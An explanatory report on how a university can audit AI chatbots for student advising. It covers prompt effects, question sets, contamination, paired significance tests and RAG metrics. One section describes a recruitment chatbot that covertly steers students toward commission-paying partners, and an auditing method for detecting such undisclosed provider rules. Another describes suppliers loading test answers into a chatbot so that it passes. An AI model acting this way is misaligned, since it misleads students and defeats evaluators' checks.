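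The grades are less useful. Song and colleagues recommend choosing a model for steadiness first and mean score second. By that rule, Qwen3-32B, graded AAA, ranks above Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded BBB. Yet Flash-Lite's worst overall score across the ten prompts, 63.3, was higher than Qwen's best, 61. The grades are also imprecise. With ten prompts, and assuming roughly normal scores, a measured standard deviation of 1.5 is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.8, a range that includes all four grades. Some of the spread may also come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from the prompts. A university would do better to report each model's mean and worst scores, and to run each prompt more than once.

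### Tuning a prompt for each model

Tuning is closest to what a university does when it builds its own chatbot, because its staff will keep adjusting the prompt until the chosen model works well. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning changes which model scores highest. They compared five models from 2024 on eight sets of tasks, several of them from the software company SAP. GPT-4o suggested improvements to the instructions, and the software kept a new version only if it scored higher on separate validation questions. All five models had the same procedure and the same limits on the number of examples.

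They compared the rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, adjusted for ties. Five models make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.2 means six pairs kept their order and four swapped. The average tau was 0.23. On questions to a business chatbot about company products, a task fairly close to student advising, tau was −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs swapped. When the task was simply to sort users' requests into three types, the ranking hardly changed. Tuning sometimes lowered a model's score. The researchers tuned each model only once per task, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

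Much of the benefit may come from simply asking models to reason step by step. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks. This instruction raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and automatic tuning after that added almost nothing. The prompt could also make a large difference to comparisons between models. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34% to 21% under the standard prompt, but with each model's best prompt Claude was slightly ahead, by 35.3% to 34.7%. OpenAI had already trained o3 Mini to reason before answering, so the instruction helped it little. Most of the models in the study did not reason by default, and the effect is probably smaller for models that do.

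Tuning is fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts, the same tuning questions and about the same amount of staff time. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how much effort went into each model's prompt. The tuning questions must also be separate from the test questions, or the winner may simply be the model whose prompt best fits those questions. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, as a rule of thumb. That is a poor split for a university with 200 questions, because it leaves only 40 to 60 for the comparison. Corsi and colleagues tuned on 20% and tested on 80%, which makes more sense when the aim is to choose between models. Even with the smaller tuning set, choosing the prompts took more than 12,000 machine marks, compared with 1,824 for the final test.

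A university building its own chatbot can combine the designs by starting with one shared prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, dropping only the models that are far behind, and tuning prompts for the two or three that remain. It should be cautious about what counts as far behind, because a 13-point lead disappeared in the medical test. It can then try a few variations of each tuned prompt to check that a small edit doesn't ruin the answers.

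### When the buyer is choosing a finished product

All three designs assume that the university controls the prompt, which is rarely true of a finished product. Suppose the university tests the bare models with prompt 1, concludes that X is better, and buys a chatbot built on X. If the supplier's system prompt resembles prompt 2, the chatbot scores 72, when a similar one built on Y would have scored 81.

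A bare model and a product can differ substantially even when the same company makes both. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat page and the API, which developers use to send requests straight to a model. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent. The rankings carried over only partly, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but lost to it on the chat page (88.3% to 89.0%).

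Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy either. They could not confirm that the chat page and the API used exactly the same version of each model, so a version difference may explain part of the gap. Similarly, a university can rarely check which model version a supplier's product uses.

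The gap varies in size and direction, so a buyer can't correct for it by taking three or four points off the bare model's score. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how readily models endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

The university should therefore test the finished products with the suppliers' own prompts. This is in effect a comparison of tuned prompts, except that the suppliers did the tuning and put unequal effort into it. The inequality is acceptable here because the university will benefit from whatever work the supplier put in, at least until the supplier changes the prompt.

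Wang and colleagues' method is a good model for such a test. They opened new accounts, switched off memory and personalisation, started a new chat for every question, and sent each question to all the versions within seconds. They also removed the formatting before grading so that an answer's appearance could not affect its score. Suppliers' terms of service may forbid automated questioning, so the university should get written permission before the trial.

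## The identical question set, and when a difference between models is real

A university testing finished products can't control their system prompts, so its questions matter even more. It has to ask every product the same questions, and enough of them to distinguish a real difference in quality from chance.

### Where the questions come from

The obvious source of questions is what students have already asked in emails, chat transcripts and notes of phone calls. Real messages contain misspellings and the muddled order in which worried people explain things, while questions invented by staff tend to be tidier. Someone has to remove names and passport numbers before sending any of this to a supplier.

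But logs contain only the questions students thought to ask. An applicant who doesn't know that her visa limits part-time study won't ask about it, and a rule that causes problems for two students a year may not appear in six months of emails. Advisers remember those cases, so the auditor can ask each adviser which mistakes have made a student lose a visa, a deposit or a term, and write test questions from the answers.

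The curriculum is the natural source of test questions for a tutor. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), a test of language models in Sinhala, follows Sri Lanka's national curriculum across subjects and school levels. A curriculum lists the topics to cover, but not how a confused pupil would ask about them.

Sorting the questions into a grid makes the gaps visible. This invented grid holds 300 advising questions:

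| Topic | Mistake has minor consequences | Mistake has serious consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas and work rights | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Fees and funding | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Admission requirements | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Courses and credits | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Campus services | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The question set includes more questions about visas than any other topic because mistakes there do the most harm, though students may ask about campus services more often. The overall score therefore does not estimate the error rate students will encounter, even if the individual questions are realistic.

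The auditor should also vary the difficulty and the language. Using three levels of difficulty and three languages expands the grid to 90 cells, with about three questions in each. Three questions are enough to spot a gap but far too few to score a cell, so the auditor should report results only for larger groups, such as all the visa questions.

Asking the same questions in every language helps show whether a low score comes from the language or the test format. *Arkios* (2026) describes a small English and Nepali model that scored 24.0% on a Nepali reading test when it had to answer with a letter from A to D, which is no better than guessing. It scored 23.6% on the same questions in English, so the problem was answering with letters. When the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, the Nepali result rose to 30.6%, which is still poor but above chance.

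### Answer keys with dates

Each question needs an answer key that records the correct answer, the official page it comes from, the date of that page, and the date when someone should check the answer again. For advising, the key should also list the omissions and false statements that would make a response wrong.

Dates matter most when the university reuses the set. If the limit on working hours changes between two rounds of testing, the auditor has to write a new answer key for that question and should compare the rounds only on questions whose keys stayed the same. Otherwise, a change in the law could be mistaken for a change in the model.

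Even answer keys that experts have checked contain mistakes. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to compare models, until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a replacement. OpenAI had audited 27.6% of the tasks, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about one-sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A university can do a simpler check by having someone reread the key for every question that all the models got wrong.

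### Contamination and hidden questions

The other fault OpenAI found was contamination, which occurs when test questions, or paraphrases, translations or discussions of them, enter a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions among the ways this happens. A contaminated model may score well on the test even if it can't answer similar questions outside it.

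It is fair for a model to be trained on the government's visa page, because an adviser ought to know the rules. In advising, the test questions are more likely to leak through the supplier. A supplier that sees them during a demonstration can add the answers to its chatbot's stored library, perhaps with good intentions. The chatbot will then pass the test without improving on other questions.

Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data doesn't solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases and fragments of solutions can remain and still point to the right answer. In experiments reported in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training models on reworded equivalents of some test questions could also raise their accuracy on the rest of the test, but mostly not on related tests. Buyers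 can't count on detecting such contamination, because a review of 55 studies, summarised in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no detection method that worked consistently.

The university should therefore keep part of its set, perhaps a third, hidden from both the public and suppliers. It should also write some new questions for each round. If a product does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, the university should be suspicious. But the experiments with reworded questions suggest that hidden questions protect less well if they follow the same pattern as the published ones. Hidden questions also stop being fully secret once the supplier's servers have processed them, so the university should get the supplier's written promise not to keep them or train on them.

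In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, organisations can contribute their own datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them. The first tasks are in image analysis, so the programme does not yet help with visa advice.

All versions of a question have to stay on the same side when the auditor splits a set, whether the split is between open and hidden questions or between questions for tuning prompts and for testing. If the auditor tunes a prompt on a fee question in English and then tests it on the Spanish translation, the test partly repeats the tuning.

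Versions of the same question can easily end up in both parts of a split dataset. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used maths problems that other researchers had made by varying 100 school questions at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the problems separately within each level. In every split, at least 28 of the 35 or so original questions in one part also appeared in the other at a different difficulty. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged, but the 95% intervals from one method of correcting error bars then contained the true score 76% of the time, down from 80%. Some of that drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions to estimate from.

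### Questions with no right answer

Students also ask questions that have no answer key, such as which country they should study in. A recruitment firm that earns commission from partner universities could build a chatbot that steers students towards those universities while making only true statements.

Comparing a chatbot with other models is one way to test for undisclosed rules that serve its provider's interests. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) developed this method in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They put the same questions to a target model and a group of baseline models from different providers, then measured how much the target's answers differed from the baselines'.

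They did this with two measures. They used an embedding model to calculate the average distance in meaning between the target's answer and the others. They also had a language model score each answer for signs such as evasion and slanted framing, then compared the target's score with the median score of the other answers.

On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 hosted by DeepSeek had an average distance of 0.056, against 0.023 for the baselines. The same model hosted by Amazon did not stand out. Neither version stood out on 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States. On 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot stood out (0.052 against 0.027), but the open Llama 4 model did not. These differences are another reason to test the finished product.

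The researchers also repeated the analysis with each of the eight models as the target, a check that every user of this method should run. On the American questions, the distance measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot by margins far too large to be chance. The judge found nothing unusual in either, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum attributed the result to style. Distance is therefore useful for deciding which answers to read but proves little by itself.

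A model that stands out isn't necessarily wrong. If every baseline repeats last year's visa rule, the only correct model will stand out. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that the result also depends on the choice of baselines, since most of theirs were Western. A university checking a recruitment firm's chatbot would need baselines whose makers don't earn the same commissions. It could also count how often each product recommends the firm's partners, which would be easier to explain to the supplier.

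### Why identical questions help

Suppose models A and B answer the same 300 questions, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 210 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 30 |

Model A answers 250 of the 300 questions correctly (83.3%) and model B answers 230 (76.7%), so A leads by 6.7 percentage points. The university wants to know whether A would still lead on a different 300 questions of the same kind.

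*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that the auditor could have asked. The standard error estimates how much a result typically varies from one sample to another. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value.

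The best way to calculate the interval here is question by question. Score a question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they do equally well. The average is (40 − 20)/300 = 0.0667, which is A's lead. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score:

variance = 60/300 − 0.0667² = 0.1956

standard error = √(0.1956/300) = 0.0255

95% interval = 6.7 ± 1.96 × 2.55 = 1.7 to 11.7 points

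This is a paired comparison. An unpaired comparison uses only the two overall scores. The variance of a single right-or-wrong mark is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so it is 0.1389 for A and 0.1789 for B:

standard error = √((0.1389 + 0.1789)/300) = 0.0325

95% interval = 6.7 ± 1.96 × 3.25 = 0.3 to 13.0 points

The paired interval is narrower because it accounts for both models having taken the same exam. Some questions are easy for both and some are hard for both, and that variation cancels out when the auditor subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens the unpaired case to comparing a student who scored 50% on this year's exam with another who scored 60% on last year's, which may have been easier. Without pairing, an auditor would need about 490 questions to get the precision that 300 give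 with pairing.

McNemar's test uses only the 60 questions on which the models disagree. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and the split would usually be close to 30–30. The usual statistic subtracts 1 from the gap to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.02

The corresponding p-value is 0.014, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.4% of the time. A's lead is statistically significant at the common 5% threshold. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a free Python library that runs this test from a table of marks. For fewer than 25 disagreements, the library calculates the exact coin-toss probability instead.

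If the auditor had asked only 100 questions and got the same proportions, A's lead would still be 6.7 points, but the paired interval would run from −2.0 to 15.3. Since that includes zero, the auditor couldn't rule out that the models are equally good or that B is slightly better.

### How many questions to ask

The auditor can estimate the necessary number in advance with Miller's formula. For a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is:

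number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gap²

With a variance of 0.1956 and a gap of 0.0667, the formula gives about 345 questions. A test with 300 questions would detect a true lead of this size about three times in four, and a test with 100 questions only about one time in three. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed if the variance stays the same. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions, even if a model's score on a question never varies between runs. Few universities will write that many, so most won't be able to separate models this close.

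Failing to find a difference is not evidence that two models are equal, because the test may have been too small. To show that they are equal for practical purposes, the university has to decide beforehand which gap is too small to matter. If it chooses 3 points, the whole interval for the difference has to lie between −3 and +3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance and also compares a model with itself to check the procedure. If the procedure regularly finds a significant difference between two runs of the same model, it is faulty.

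### Asking each question more than once

A score is uncertain because it depends on which questions the audit uses and because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty from varying answers.

How much repeated answers help depends on how consistent the models are. In a simplified example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Three answers, as in the earlier plan for 200 questions, would cut it by 44% and make the interval about a quarter narrower. The auditor has to average the three marks for each question before calculating the interval, because treating the 600 marks as separate questions would make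 it far too narrow.

In paired comparisons, Wang found that variation between a model's answers to the same question is typically larger than variation due to the choice of questions, so it is often worth asking each question several times. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each question lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

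Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers vary less. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time will always get it right, and one that would be correct 40% of the time will always get it wrong. This makes the average scores on individual questions more extreme, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance that repeating the questions can't remove. The test would also no longer measure the product as students will use it.

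Sometimes only the questions in the set matter. If a chatbot will answer just 50 approved questions, the auditor can test all 50, and the only remaining uncertainty is how much its answers vary between runs, which the auditor can measure by repeating the questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, an article introducing that work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. A chatbot that takes open-ended visa questions has to do well on the wider range.

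### Related questions count for less

The calculations so far assume that the 300 questions are independent. Suppose the auditor in fact wrote 60 questions and reworded each of them to make five versions. A model that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the others, so the set contains less information than its size suggests. The standard adjustment is:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

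Here m is the number of versions per question, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In a paired comparison, the results are the differences between A and B. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100, and the interval for A's lead includes zero again.

Drawing questions from only a few templates can make a score much less reliable. Qiu tested one small model on sets of 100 maths problems. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. In that test ρ was about 0.74, but it was only about 0.04 for programming tasks grouped by software project. Because ρ varies this much, the auditor should estimate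 it from earlier results or a pilot. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources.

The Korea University test shows how quickly this arises in advising. Its 1,800 items cover only ten topics, and adding more student profiles would not add topics.

The auditor can resample instead of using the formula. A computer draws 60 of the original questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five versions of each, and calculates A's lead. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions in this way. The method needs a fair number of groups. Qiu found that with only ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Adding more versions of each question hardly helps. In the maths test, doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten lowered the standard deviation by only about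 2%. A university with a day to spend would gain more from writing new questions than from rewording old ones.

### Comparing more than two models

A university with four candidate models has six pairs to compare, and an auditor with fourteen configurations, as in ApplyBoard's study, has 91. If all fourteen were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% threshold would produce four or five false positives on average.

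Holm's correction deals with this by raising the p-values. The auditor multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. If A against B had the smallest p-value of six comparisons, it would rise from 0.014 to about 0.085, and A's lead would no longer be significant. If the university had decided beforehand to test only whether A should replace B, there would be one comparison and no correction would be needed. The university should record that decision before anyone sees the scores.

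Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to published scores for nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and these ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired comparisons. A paired analysis might have confirmed more of the gaps, so auditors should keep the mark for every question. None of these intervals accounts for grader errors. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors in two applications were 53–70% too small when they ignored factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt.

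### When no dangerous error appears

Before allowing a product, the university will want to know how often it gives dangerous advice, such as telling an applicant that she doesn't need a visa when she does. Suppose the auditor finds no such error in 300 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the product were certain never to make one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the formula is unreliable for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate.

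For zero errors there is a simple shortcut, the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. If a model makes no dangerous errors on 300 questions, its true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 questions without a dangerous error. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

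The relevant n is the number of questions on which a dangerous error was possible. In the grid above, only 150 questions have serious consequences, so the limit is 2%, and for the 60 serious visa questions it is 5%. Here too, a reworded question counts for less than a new one. If the 300 questions were five versions each of 60 originals, and a model always got all five versions right or all five wrong, the limit would also be 5%.

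### A gap of 0.0023 in Nepal

*Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on science and mathematics for Grades 5 to 10 in Nepal. The questions came from textbooks approved by the national curriculum centre. People familiar with the curriculum graded each answer pass or fail on seven criteria: following the prompt, factual correctness, clarity, relevance to Nepal, engagement, absence of harmful content, and a correct solution. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven pass rates.

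| Model | Clarity | Relevance to Nepal | Correct solution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9090 | 0.9782 | 0.9809 | 0.9760 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9059 | 0.9497 | 0.9958 | 0.9737 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.9010 | 0.9029 | 0.9745 | 0.9532 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.7751 | 0.8006 | 0.9511 | 0.9082 |

The paper reports scores to four decimal places but gives neither the number of questions nor error bars. Kimi K2's pass rate for relevance in Grade 5 mathematics was 0.6129, which is 19 out of 31, so that group probably had 31 questions or a multiple of 31. If the other eleven combinations of subject and grade were of similar size, the whole set had roughly 300 to 400 questions.

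Suppose there were 300 questions, with seven verdicts on each answer. GPT-4o's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 would then be about five verdicts out of 2,100. Even if the verdicts were independent, the unpaired margin of error would be about 1 percentage point in each direction, or four times the gap. Verdicts on the same answer are unlikely to be independent, which would widen the margin, though comparing the models question by question might narrow it. Without that pairing, it would take about 5,000 questions for a gap this small to exceed the margin of error.

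The order of the top two also depends on which metrics the researchers chose. GPT-4o did better on relevance and engagement, while Claude did better on following the prompt and reaching the correct solution. Leaving out either relevance or engagement would put Claude first. Acharya and colleagues sensibly place both models in the same top tier, and a school deciding between them should go by price or the metric it cares about most.

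The study does support some larger differences. GPT-4o's pass rate on clarity was 13 points higher than Kimi K2's, and with 300 questions the unpaired interval would run from about 8 to 19 points. If the graders were consistent, this is strong evidence that Kimi K2's explanations were harder for pupils to follow.

Other conclusions go beyond the evidence. All four models scored 1.0000 for avoiding harmful content, and the researchers suggest to policymakers that traditional safety is no longer the main risk of AI in schools. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 questions is compatible with a harmful-answer rate of up to about 1%, and these were ordinary textbook questions, which were unlikely to prompt harmful answers. The researchers also call Kimi K2's 39% failure rate on relevance in Grade 5 mathematics a "smoking gun". If that rate comes from 31 questions, the Wilson interval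 is about 24% to 56%.

They also report that models often did worse on material for younger pupils. Grade 5 mathematics had the lowest average of any group, at 0.899, but in science the models scored higher on Grade 5 (0.964) than on Grade 7 (0.950). All four models answered the same questions, so a few awkward ones in Grade 5 mathematics could have lowered every model's score, and averaging across the models would not have removed the effect. Testing the models on thirty new Grade 5 mathematics questions would be an easy way to check this.

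## The standard metrics: correctness, faithfulness, relevancy and unsupported claims

A significance test can show that one model scores higher than another, but the university also has to know what the score counts. Suppose an applicant asks what she needs to apply for a study permit. The official page makes six points: she needs a valid passport, a letter of acceptance, the completed application form and proof of funds for the first year, she must give fingerprints if asked, and she has to apply online. The chatbot answers:

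> You need a valid passport, a letter of acceptance, the completed application form and travel insurance. You apply online. Good luck!

This answer makes five claims. The page supports four of them and doesn't mention travel insurance. The answer also leaves out the proof of funds and the fingerprints. The common metrics give it these scores, using invented but plausible judgements in the first two rows and the last:

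| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-credit mark | Partial | 0.50 |
| Answer Accuracy | (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| Factual correctness: precision | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80 |
| Factual correctness: recall | 4 ÷ 6 | 0.67 |
| Factual correctness: F1 | 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 ÷ (0.80 + 0.67) | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80 |
| ANAH-v2 (lower is better) | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 |
| Answer relevancy | (0.93 + 0.89 + 0.88) ÷ 3 | 0.90 |

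An applicant who followed this advice would probably be refused a permit, yet the answer scores 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.9 for relevancy.

### Correctness

In ApplyBoard's method, which is the simplest, a judge marks each answer correct, partial or wrong. If a partial answer is worth half a point, the average can hide how many answers were wrong. A chatbot with 50 correct and 50 partial answers averages 0.75, and so does one with 75 correct and 25 wrong. The second misleads students on one question in four, so an audit should report how many answers got each mark.

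Nvidia's Answer Accuracy also has three levels. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* explains that a language model compares the answer with the reference and gives it 4 for an exact match, 2 for a partial match, or 0 if it is inaccurate or answers a different question. The model then repeats the comparison with the two texts swapped, and the software divides both ratings by 4 and averages them. This takes little compute, but the model gives no reason for its ratings, so an auditor can't tell whether a score of 0.5 reflects a missing bank statement or a needless remark about housing.

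Daitx and Amar name Answer Accuracy as their measure of accuracy with references, but they describe a judge that writes a short rationale and then picks one of three labels. They either adapted the metric or described it loosely, so their scores may not be comparable with other people's Answer Accuracy scores.

Factual correctness is more informative because it counts claims. The definition in Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, part of the documentation for a free evaluation package, has a language model split both the answer and the reference into claims and match them:

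precision = claims in the answer that the reference contains ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = claims in the reference that the answer contains ÷ all claims in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the chatbot adds information, and recall falls when it leaves information out. F1 combines them and lies closer to the lower of the two. Ragas reports F1 by default, but an advising audit should report recall separately so that omissions show up.

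Recall is only meaningful if the reference contains just what a good answer should contain. If the auditor uses a whole government page with 60 claims as the reference, a perfect answer with six claims has a recall of 0.1.

The scores also depend on how finely the software splits sentences into claims, which Ragas lets the user set. In the example, the fine setting produces five claims. A coarse setting might treat each of the three factual sentences as one claim. The sentence about the form and the insurance would then count as unsupported, and precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.67 for the same answer.

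ApplyBoard's "factual correctness" takes its name from this metric, but it is a score the judge assigns, without counting, to an answer written without documents. It is therefore not comparable to an F1 score.

### Support from the references

The faithfulness metric comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the package. Given one prompt, a language model breaks the answer into short statements. Given a second, it decides whether the supplied text supports each statement and briefly explains why. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total. Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, gives the same formula.

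In the study-permit example, faithfulness equals precision because the answer key and the supplied document are the same page. In a finished product they can differ, because the software checks faithfulness against the passages the product's search retrieves. If the search returns the page for the wrong country and the chatbot repeats it accurately, faithfulness is 1 and precision may be 0. *ragR* (2026), a version of these metrics for the R programming language, therefore also scores the retrieved passages, which helps separate search failures from writing failures.

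Daitx and Amar made one small change by counting a claim as supported if it appears in either the references or the student's question. This seems sensible, as a chatbot shouldn't lose marks for repeating that the student has a three-year degree. A bigger difference is that in some other evaluation software, only contradictions lower the "faithfulness" score. The page neither requires nor rules out travel insurance, so the example answer would get a perfect score there.

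In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name to label answers sentence by sentence. The model first checks whether a sentence contains a checkable fact. If not, it labels the sentence "No Fact". If so, it extracts the relevant parts of the reference and labels the sentence as supported, contradictory or unverifiable. The hallucination rate is the share of all sentences, including those with no facts, that are labelled contradictory or unverifiable.

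Dividing by the number of sentences makes the rate sensitive to style. The example answer has four sentences, one of which contains the unsupported insurance claim, so the rate is 0.25. Putting all five claims into one long sentence before "Good luck!" would raise the rate to 0.5, because one of the two sentences would be unsupported. Adding four more pleasantries to the original answer would lower it to 0.125. Faithfulness would be 0.8 in all three versions.

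This may partly explain a puzzle in ApplyBoard's results, where letting models think before answering mostly lowered faithfulness but improved ANAH v2. Thinking increased the average token count for four of the five models, the same four whose ANAH v2 scores improved. The extra text may have diluted the unsupported claims. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, from 0.35 to 0.23, while its answers grew by only 23 tokens. Daitx and Amar also describe scoring "atomic units" instead of sentences, but don't specify whether units without facts count in the denominator.

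### Relevancy

The software calculates answer relevancy backwards. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a language model reads only the answer and writes three questions that it might be answering. An embedding model converts these and the student's real question into lists of numbers, called vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the three generated ones. For two vectors, the cosine is:

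cosine = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of the first × length of the second)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the generated questions are close to the real one, the answer was probably on topic.

Relevancy should penalise incomplete answers, but it detects an omission only if the missing part would have changed the questions generated from the answer. In Ragas's example, someone asks where France is and what its capital is. An answer that gives only the location leads to questions only about location, which lowers the score. But the study-permit answer would lead to questions like "What do I need for a study permit?" whether or not it listed proof of funds.

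Relevancy scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of an answer is relevant, and scores from different embedding models aren't comparable. In the documentation, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.92, although it is a complete and direct answer to a question about when the first Super Bowl took place. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found faithfulness generally consistent with manual evaluation but relevancy relatively unreliable, and it warns that many embedding models give high similarities even to random sentences. ApplyBoard's fourteen configurations all scored between 0.64 and 0.75, and it is unclear whether students would notice the difference.

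Es and colleagues found the same contrast in the original validation. They built pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and checked whether their metrics gave the higher score to the answer human annotators preferred. The faithfulness scores matched the annotators' choices 95% of the time and the relevancy scores 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The faithfulness test was fairly easy, because one answer in each pair came from a model given the source text and the other from a model without it. The results are good evidence that faithfulness can distinguish grounded answers from ungrounded ones, but weaker evidence that a model scoring 0.75 is better than one scoring 0.69.

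A change that improves either faithfulness or relevancy may not improve the other. *All for law and law for all* (Keisha, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for a legal research tool. With GPT-4o mini, a prompt with explicit instructions on legal grounding gave the most faithful answers, while a plain prompt seemed to do better on relevancy.

Auditors should record the software version along with the settings, because a metric's formula can change while its name stays the same. In Ragas, "context relevance" used to be the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that were relevant, and is now an average of two ratings.

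### Five answers that separate the metrics

| Answer | Correctness | Faithfulness | Relevancy | ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, but absent from the references | Right | Low | High | Poor |
| Repeats an outdated reference | Wrong | High | High | Good |
| On topic but false | Wrong | Low | High | Poor |
| Accurate, but omits the decisive condition | Partial or wrong | High | Usually high | Good |
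| Justified refusal to answer | Right | Often undefined | 0 | Good |

A chatbot might truthfully tell an applicant that her bank can take a week to issue a letter, although no official page mentions it. The support metrics count this as an error, which is probably the right default for visa advice because the student has no source to check. Still, an adviser should read a sample of the unsupported claims before the university concludes that a model invents things, because some of them may belong in the documents.

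When the reference is outdated, faithfulness scores favour outdated answers over current ones. If the university's page still shows last year's financial threshold, a chatbot that gives the new figure loses marks for faithfulness. A correctness score reveals the problem only if someone has updated the answer key.

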